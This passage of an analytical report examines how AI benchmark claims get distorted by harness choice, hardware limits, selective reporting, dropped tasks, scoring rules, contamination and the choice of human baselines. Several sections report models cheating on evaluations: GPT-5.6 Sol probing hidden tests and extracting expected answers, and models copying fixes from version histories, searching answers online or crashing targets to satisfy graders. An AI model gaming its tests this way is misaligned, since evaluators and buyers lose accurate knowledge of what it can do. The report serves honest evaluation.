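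OpenAI also ran the July test itself and had an obvious interest in explaining away a poor result. The effect now has better support, since ARC Prize found an even larger gain with Astra, and Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, found one with a Google model.

In response to OpenAI, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said he accepts general-purpose API settings that are open to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He said that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

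In April, ARC Prize's benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, by which it meant anything beyond the minimal shared interface. ARC Prize now reports both harnesses and labels them separately. This is better than choosing one, because a score from the Standard harness supports a claim about models under equal conditions, and a score from the Provider Adapter supports a claim about what a developer can build with the provider's features.

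### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

Reporting two scores doesn't help if readers compare the wrong pair. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the scores differed in both model and harness.

The Next Web corrected its coverage on this point. Its launch story had given the two figures without mentioning the harnesses, and a later article had used the same basis to describe Astra as matching humans. The Next Web wrote that the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

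The wrong comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, gives a gap of 92.1 points. The two models are 54.9 points apart on the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter and changing its effort from max to high.

Even the corrected comparison assumes that both models ran in the same version of the Standard harness. In April, ARC Prize told models in the prompt that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. By late September, it was explicitly inviting them to include any context to be kept for later turns. If Sol got the older wording and Astra the newer one, the change in wording may account for some of the 54.9 points.

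The Decoder's headline about Sol beating Opus 5 has a similar problem. Sol's 38.3% came from OpenAI's own harness on the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. Readers can't correct for the difference between the sets because ARC Prize has made conflicting statements about it. The April paper says the private games are significantly harder, but the testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which fits the April paper.

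### A claim of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source software kit for building agents, also advertised a near-perfect score in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. It says its harness enabled Opus 5 to complete every level, compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%, and concludes that much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a harness.

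That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the comparison is unfair because Strands almost certainly used the public games, while the official 30.16% comes from the semi-private ones. The announcement mentions scripts that the agent wrote "across 25 games", which matches the public set. The semi-private set has 55.

Scores near 100% are not unusual on the public games, which anyone can study. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves. By the end of July, its community leaderboard already listed self-reported scores of 99.0%, 99.9% and 100% from other harnesses, at costs of $400, $654 and $2,986.

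Strands also says it used the same minimal harness that developers put into products every day. The general toolkit may be the same, but the code in the announcement includes parts written for this benchmark. It has the agent give actions in the game's own format and uses tools from PRO-LONG, a system that researchers built around ARC-AGI-3. The agent could also run commands, search logs and write Python programs, none of which models can do with the Standard harness.

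The claim may still be accurate for the public games, and Strands deserves credit for publishing the code so others can check it. Good results with the same harness on games its builders had never seen would be better evidence of Opus 5's ability as a general agent.

Gains from a harness don't reliably carry over to new games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of a game outside those three, but left it at 0% in another game outside them. ARC Prize concluded that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones, though this harness did help in one of the two games it wasn't built around.

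*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) let models rewrite their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Scores on the development games could rise while scores on held-out games fell. Of 18 final harnesses that were cheaper to run, only five gained more than five points on the held-out games.

### How the server changes a coding score

A developer can raise a coding agent's score by giving its machine more memory, even when using the same model and harness as everyone else.

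Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It used six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended processor and memory limits to no limits. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement.

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. But the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

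As memory increased beyond three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra memory let the model use methods that had been impossible before. On a statistics task, for instance, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the machine ran out before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and didn't need the packages.

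A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, just as a harness can. Raising the limit shifts the advantage from models that choose methods that need little memory to models that make good use of large tools. Evaluators can reasonably set a low or a high limit, but they should state it and apply it to every model.

The effect varies between benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic saw the same pattern in several of its own models but had not tested other companies' models rigorously.

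It recommends that evaluators publish both the memory they guarantee to each task and the point at which the machine stops the task. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know the settings matched. That threshold is sensible for coding agents but would have been far too low for ARC-AGI-3, where the harness alone could change the score by more than 35 points.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and now give every task eight hours. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, also ran the calibration tests for that version. A rival might want someone independent to repeat them, although the benchmark's data and settings are public. The maintainers say that such changes require new runs, so a developer's score from version 4.0 isn't comparable with a rival's from version 3.0.

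### Running both models on both harnesses

Developers can gain a lot from their choice of harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one model's scores differed by up to 27.4 points across five harnesses. In the same study, one of the harnesses scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. A developer could therefore make a rival's harness look poor by connecting it badly.

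The best harness for one model isn't always the best for another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that the direction of the effect changed with the model, and *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses. An evaluator can check for this by testing both models on both harnesses. Suppose the results are:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
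|---|---:|---:|
| Model A | 60% | 72% |
| Model B | 55% | 76% |

A's developer could advertise a 17-point lead by comparing A's 72% with B's 55%, and B's developer could advertise a 16-point lead by comparing B's 76% with A's 60%. All four scores are correct, but each developer has given its own model the better harness. When both models use the same harness, A leads by 5 points on harness 1 and trails by 4 on harness 2.

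The evaluator should run each combination more than once, because a small reversal can easily be luck. If each cell has a standard error of 2 points, the gap between the models in one column has a standard error of 2.8 points. The change in that gap from one harness to the other has a standard error of 4 points, so the 9-point change in the example would be fairly convincing, but a 4-point change wouldn't.

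The comparison of Astra and Sol has only three of the four cells:

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | missing |

OpenAI's 38.3% can't substitute for the missing score, because it came from the public games. If Sol scored 45% on the Provider Adapter with the semi-private games, Astra would lead by about 55 points on both harnesses, but if it scored 90%, Astra would lead by only 10 points for developers who use OpenAI's context features.

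The evaluator should use the same tasks, the same version of each harness, the same rule for setting reasoning effort and the same server limits in all four runs. If a harness relies on a provider's features, each model should use its own provider's equivalent, and the evaluator should list what those features do. The evaluator should publish all four scores with their costs, including any where the preferred model loses.

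## Choosing the tasks, the scoring rule and the test conditions

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same harness and still publish different scores. They may choose different benchmarks, leave out different tasks or define success differently. They may also differ in what they let the model use during the test, such as the internet. In a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the scoring rule moved the result from about 11 hours to more than 270.

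### Which benchmarks the developer publishes

A developer can test a model on many benchmarks and publish only the results where the model beats its rivals. Leech and colleagues call this benchmark hacking, a term they also use for choosing easy or outdated tests.

Suppose models A and B are equally good overall, but the gap between them varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points. On 12 benchmarks, each model will lead on about six. If A's developer publishes only A's wins, the average published lead will be about 2.4 points, because the positive half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations. B's developer can claim the same lead from the other six. Rerunning the published tests may not expose this selection, since each model may really be better at the tasks in the six benchmarks its developer chose.

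Developers publish scores for few enough benchmarks that they could be choosing the favorable ones. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the possible combinations. Artificial Analysis's results, which cover 605 configurations on just 14 benchmarks, filled 64.2%. But nobody would expect a developer to run all 148 benchmarks, so the gaps alone don't show that developers hid bad results.

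Developers may have good reasons to drop a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so it barely distinguishes between them. But Indian models show their strongest results on these two benchmarks, so the omission removes the comparison most favourable to them. The study adds that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

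Researchers have had little success separating these motives statistically. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a standard correction for selective samples to results from research papers. The correction estimates whether papers tend to report a result when it is better than expected. The estimated correlation was 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition datasets, which suggests selective reporting, but −0.90 for machine translation, which suggests the opposite. Eight of the 13 fits gave a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't settle the question. A reliable estimate would need something that affects whether researchers report a result but not how good it is, such as a conference's page limit.

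The more direct test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant sign of strategic reporting. But it compared only nine benchmarks that developers had quoted with ten that they had not, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Some omissions are easier to interpret because they cover a whole type of ability. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual benchmark. A buyer who needs a model to work in Swahili or Hindi can't tell from the English scores in those announcements whether it will.

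To spot missing benchmarks, a reader needs a list of those on which the developer might have been expected to report scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) built such a list for another purpose, by keeping every benchmark cited in at least two release reports. A reader can compile a similar list from rivals' latest announcements and the developer's previous one. A benchmark that every developer has dropped has probably become too easy, but if only one developer has dropped a benchmark that its rivals still report, the reader should ask for the score.

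### Leaving out some of the tasks

A developer can also report a benchmark score that leaves out some of the tasks. For months, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explained that 23 of the 500 tasks could not run on the company's infrastructure, and listed them. OpenAI was still using only the other 477 when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, which OpenAI published on 15 September 2025, gave the same reason for leaving out the 23 and said that the company had fixed the problem and now reported on all 500.

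A reader can work out how much the missing tasks might matter. If a model scores p on m tasks out of N, it solved p × m of them. The lowest possible score on the full benchmark assumes it would fail every missing task, and the highest assumes it would solve them all:

lowest = p × m / N

highest = (p × m + N − m) / N

For example, a score of 73.4% on 477 tasks means the model solved 350. Its score on all 500 would be between 70.0% (350/500) and 74.6% (373/500). The table also gives the bounds for two of OpenAI's published scores.

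| | Score on 477 tasks | Lowest on 500 | Highest on 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| Example | 73.4% | 70.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

OpenAI itself published the lower bound for GPT-4.1. The bounds are 4.6 points apart when 23 of 500 tasks are missing, so a rival that scored 73% on all 500 could be better or worse than the model in the example. If both developers left out the same 23 tasks, readers could compare the two scores, but only as scores on the other 477.

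GPT-5's scores give a rough check on how hard the missing tasks were. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*, GPT-5 scored 74.9% at launch and 72.8% a month later, after OpenAI began using the full set. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved only about seven of the 23 restored tasks, or 30%, compared with 75% of the others. But other settings may have changed, and chance alone could produce a difference of 2 points between runs.

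Independent evaluators also leave tasks out. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it excludes 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before moving to all 500. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It expects a far smaller effect, because at least one model had solved 11 of the 16 in other tests. Removing the 16 tasks from the public results for GPT-5 Mini lowered its score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

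Leaving out tasks becomes gaming if the developer chooses which to omit after seeing which ones its model failed. A model that solved 350 of 500 tasks would score 70.0%, and dropping 23 of its failures would raise that to 73.4%. Leech and colleagues call this subset hacking. To rule it out, a developer can settle the task list before testing, use it for every model and publish it so that others can run the missing tasks.

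Not everyone who leaves tasks out discloses it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes papers that report a result on a benchmark after testing only part of it, without saying so or explaining how they chose the part. The number itself sometimes gives this away. One run over 500 tasks can only produce a multiple of 0.2%, so a score of 74.9% must come from a different number of tasks or an average of several runs. (GPT-5's 74.9% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 477 either, so OpenAI probably averaged runs as well.)

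### What counts as a success

Many agentic tasks have several steps, and an evaluator can either give credit for each step or require the model to finish the whole task. Suppose model A completes nine of the ten steps in every task, while model B completes half of the tasks perfectly and completes no steps in the rest. With partial credit, A scores 90% and B scores 50%. With all-or-nothing scoring, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%.

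Partial credit can be useful to someone who plans to finish the work by hand, but all-or-nothing scoring is better evidence that a model can work unsupervised. A developer that compares its own partial score with a rival's all-or-nothing score is comparing different measurements. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, for example, has both kinds of score.

The grader can also change the ranking. MultiChallenge tests whether a model remembers and uses information from earlier in a conversation, and a second model grades the answers. OpenAI published results from the default grader and from its own o3-mini:

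| Model | Default grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% |

GPT-4.5 led o3-mini by 3.9 points with the default grader, but the two were level when o3-mini did the grading. GPT-4o's score rose even more than o3-mini's with that change, which suggests that o3-mini wasn't simply favouring its own answers. In OpenAI's launch highlights, GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 10.5 points with the default grader. With o3-mini as the grader, the lead was 6.3 points.

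A model's score on a multiple-choice test can depend on how the evaluator extracts the chosen letter from its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI used a model to do this instead of a simple text-matching program, which raised GPT-4o's score from about 46% to 54% but changed GPT-4.1's by less than a point. OpenAI's results table nevertheless lists GPT-4o at 46.0% and GPT-4.1 at 66.3%. If the 46.0% comes from the text-matching program, as it appears to, about 8 of the 20 points between the two models come from the extraction method.

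### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators must also decide how to score a model that passes a task by breaking the rules. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, faced an extreme case of this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In some attempts, Sol exploited the test system to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted code that described the expected answer.

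| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The last result is far longer than any task in the test, so it depends on extending a trend well beyond the data. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a horizon of many hours. The resulting interval goes up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

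The three scoring rules measure different things. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 62.5% (50 of 80) if the evaluator excludes the tasks on which it cheated. The first score measures how often the model does the task as asked. It may understate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve some of those 20 tasks honestly. The second measures how often the model can satisfy the grader by any means. The third would estimate honest skill well only if the tasks on which the model cheated were of typical difficulty, and a model may be more likely to cheat on hard tasks.

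A buyer comparing models could reach opposite conclusions depending on the scoring rule. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would be more than 20 times as long. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

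OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Sol's cheating doesn't show that OpenAI tried to inflate the result, because models can learn to exploit graders during training without anyone wanting them to. A developer games the test when it knows that some passes came from cheating and still presents the total as evidence of programming skill. METR avoided that problem by publishing all three results and explaining the difference, even though it could not give a reliable score.

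### Tasks the model has seen before

A model that passes a task without cheating may still have an unfair advantage because its training data included the answer. Developers train models on text and code from the web, which often includes public benchmarks. Some also train on conversations with users, who may have pasted in test questions. Leech and colleagues therefore consider many kinds of this contamination plausibly accidental. They report that removing contamination from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, lowered the scores of two older open models, StarCoderBase and Pythia-12B, by 25.9% and 57.1%.

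Developers can search their training data for test questions, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't search that data. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* found no analysis of such contamination in 87% of the releases it audited, and developers reported no contamination results for any of the eight closed models. Disclosure may be getting worse, as *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared successive releases within 17 model families and found that developers' disclosures about training shrank more often than they grew.

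An outsider can instead write new tasks that match the old ones in subject and difficulty, and check whether the model's score falls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models that were more likely to reproduce the public questions word for word tended to lose more on the new ones, although the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Many leading models showed little sign of overfitting. Evaluators therefore can't assume that all models' scores on a public benchmark are equally inflated, and the book advises them to audit each model separately.

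Such an audit needs plenty of new tasks. If a model scores 80% on 500 public tasks and 70% on 100 new ones, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is barely large enough to rule out chance. The gap may also exist because the new tasks are harder. An evaluator can check that by giving both sets to people or to a model whose training ended before the public benchmark appeared.

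### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company had re-examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details that were not in the task, such as a particular function name, so a model could write a working repair and still fail.

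That percentage covers only the tasks that were difficult for o3, because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) were faulty, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If a model could not pass any of those 82 fairly, its highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

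OpenAI also looked for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to draw out memorized material from the model being tested. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but that appeared only in a later version of the software.

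OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The audit found some tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The best pass rate had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model with the best rate must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what the hidden tests required or found the answer somewhere.

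OpenAI was judging benchmarks on which it competed, and it had a commercial reason to want SWE-bench Pro discredited. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in an Artificial Analysis index. When Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and Codex overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

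However, Artificial Analysis made that change in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories. OpenAI's earlier audit also criticised a benchmark that the company had built, and showed that its own model had memorised answers. These facts make the findings more credible.

The first audit's design is more suspect than OpenAI's motives. OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find faults that had lowered models' scores and to miss any that had raised them. An independent audit should include a random sample of the tasks that models usually pass.

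### Early access to FrontierMath

A benchmark can stay off the web and still be available to one developer. Epoch AI presented FrontierMath as protected against gaming, but OpenAI had paid for its creation. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

Some critics claimed that OpenAI could see the entire benchmark. AI Engineer's *The Benchmarks Game* (2025), a write-up of a talk by the head of an evaluation company, corrects this claim by citing Epoch AI's clarification that it planned to keep a holdout set for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

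Withholding solutions prevents a developer from training directly on the official answers, but the developer can still study which kinds of mathematics the benchmark covers, write similar practice problems or pay mathematicians to solve the questions. It could also choose among variants of its model by their scores on the problems it can mark, which would give it an advantage without any training on the test.

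There is no public evidence that OpenAI did any of this. Its employees described FrontierMath as a strongly held-out test, and AI Engineer stresses that access doesn't prove contamination. The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's o3 scores doesn't prove it either, because the two tests differed in several other ways.

Epoch AI could look for an effect of OpenAI's access to solutions by comparing a model's score on problems whose solutions were withheld with its score on the rest. With a small holdout of 50 problems and a true score of 25%, the standard error would be about 6 points, so only a large advantage would be detectable. OpenAI's rivals would also want to know whether they could get the same access before accepting a comparison.

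### What the model can reach during the test

A model that has never seen a benchmark may still find the answers while it works. An agent with internet access can search for them, and one that can run commands may find them in the files on its machine.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an AI tool to look for cheating in records of CAISI's past tests. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic marking.

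| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| Cybench (security exercises) | Solution contamination | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | at least 4.8% |

The rates for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are too small to affect most comparisons, but the 4.8% rate for CVE-Bench could easily change a ranking. In those cases, models got credit for crashing the target system without using the vulnerability they were supposed to find. The true rates may be higher, because the search may have missed some cases.

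Other tests showed larger effects. In a background article on the same work, NIST says that the testing company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

A developer can reasonably argue that a test should allow internet access because customers have it too, if the model uses it as a customer would, for instance to read a software manual. But a customer's new problem has no published answer, so a score that depends on finding one doesn't show how well the model would solve that problem. Evaluators can allow general browsing and block the sites that host the answers. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks the network entirely and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix.

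Under CAISI's definition of cheating, a pass is invalid if the model got it without doing what the evaluator meant to measure, even if the instructions never prohibited the shortcut. The definition doesn't depend on what the model understood or intended. NIST adds that counting invalid passes puts models that follow the intended rules at a disadvantage.

To find this kind of cheating, an evaluator should check the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, for searches that name the benchmark, attempts to read the tests, changes to the marking code and correct answers that appear without any work leading to them. Hamin and Edelman recommend using AI tools to help people review many transcripts.

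Evaluators can also include tasks that no model can solve honestly, so that any pass reveals cheating. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

When an evaluator finds an invalid pass, the best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task for every model in the comparison. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can count the invalid passes as failures and report how many there were alongside the score. A developer that reports only the total should be ready to release the transcripts, because without them nobody else can tell how many passes were genuine.

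## Choosing the people: teams, comparison groups and unseen help

The people involved in a capability evaluation can change its result even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. They may use the AI during the test, serve as the comparison group, tune the setup beforehand or give unreported help. A developer that chooses these people can make a system look better than it is. An evaluator can do the same unintentionally by recruiting whoever is available.

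### How moving staff can look like uplift

Suppose a company has two engineering teams, each with three members who score 60, 80 and 100 on the same kind of work. The company gives one team an AI system and, at the same time, swaps that team's weakest member for the other team's strongest.

| | Assisted team | Other team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Before the swap | 60, 80, 100 (average 80) | 60, 80, 100 (average 80) | 0 |
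| After the swap | 80, 100, 100 (average 93.3) | 60, 60, 80 (average 66.7) | 26.7 |

The assisted team now leads by 26.7 points. This looks like uplift, but the AI has not changed anyone's performance, and the six scores still add up to 480.

A careful reader might notice if moving people between teams lowered the other team's average, but such a move can also raise both averages. This happens when the people who move score below the average of the team they leave and above the average of the team they join. It is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American comedian that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

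For example, an AI-assisted group scores 70, 90 and 110, an average of 90, and an ordinary group scores 40, 50 and 60, an average of 50. If the person who scores 70 moves to the ordinary group, the averages rise to 100 and 55. Both averages rise whenever the person who moves is below the average of the group they leave and above the average of the group they join.

The company could then report that output per person rose by 11% in the assisted group and by 10% in the other, even though the six people still produce 420 in total, or 70 each. Readers might conclude that the AI helped its users and that the benefits spread to their colleagues.

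Both examples are hypothetical. Something similar could happen innocently if a manager gives new tools to the best engineers first, or moves someone who dislikes them to another team. Anyone making a claim about AI-assisted research or engineering should therefore report who was on each team and whether anyone changed teams during the comparison.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research. One is to record how many researchers each team has, how senior they are and how their performance varies. Keeping these records over time could reveal both kinds of regrouping. Chan and colleagues caution that salaries, code commits and similar measures are poor guides to research performance, and that headcount also changes for unrelated reasons.

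Chan and colleagues also warn that organisations may leave out weak evaluation results or report them selectively. A company that sells autonomous agents has a particular reason to withhold results showing that people working with the AI do far better than the AI alone, because they could undermine its marketing. The paper doesn't present this incentive as evidence that a company has hidden such a result.

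### METR's trials of programming speed

The evidence is better for a different problem, in which people choose whether to take part and which tasks to bring. METR ran into this when it tried to repeat a trial of experienced programmers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

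The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A company that relies on staff surveys could therefore report a large gain in good faith when its staff had slowed down.

Google had found the opposite a year earlier. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two trials used different people, tasks and tools, so their results don't contradict each other. A vendor could quote Google's result and a sceptic could quote METR's, but neither shows how AI affects programmers' speed in general. Paradis and colleagues caution against assuming their result applies elsewhere.

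METR began its second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the original trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

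The second trial seems to show that AI had begun to save time, but METR considers its results unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers.

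Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be only 10%. Assigning the submitted tasks at random can't correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial.

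Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is. Others struggled to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much larger. The change from +19% to −18% warrants equal caution, since only ten developers returned and the two intervals overlap.

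In METR's trial, this selection probably made AI look less useful. A vendor could produce the opposite bias by recruiting enthusiasts and letting them submit only tasks that suit its product. Even if the vendor assigned those tasks at random and reported every result accurately, the trial could still overstate what an ordinary customer would gain.

METR is considering several changes, each with drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks of their own, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would make them less selective about which tasks they submit, but more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

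### Who sets the human baseline

A developer can also change a claim by choosing the people its model has to beat. ARC Prize's baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from members of the public it tested in San Francisco, and its published counts of them range from 458 to about 500. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says each participant received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved, and got only one attempt at each game.

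ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. In its data for the 25 public games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only two of 12 players succeeded.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck earlier. The choice of group and statistic can greatly change the result. If ten people try a level and four complete it, using 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, an AI that needs 40 does worse than the median of 35 but better than seven of the ten people who tried.

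| Human baseline | Actions | AI's score on the level |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fastest player | 20 | 25% |
| Second-fastest player | 30 | 56% |
| Median of players who finished | 40 | 100% |
| Median of all ten players | did not finish | no score, but the AI did better |

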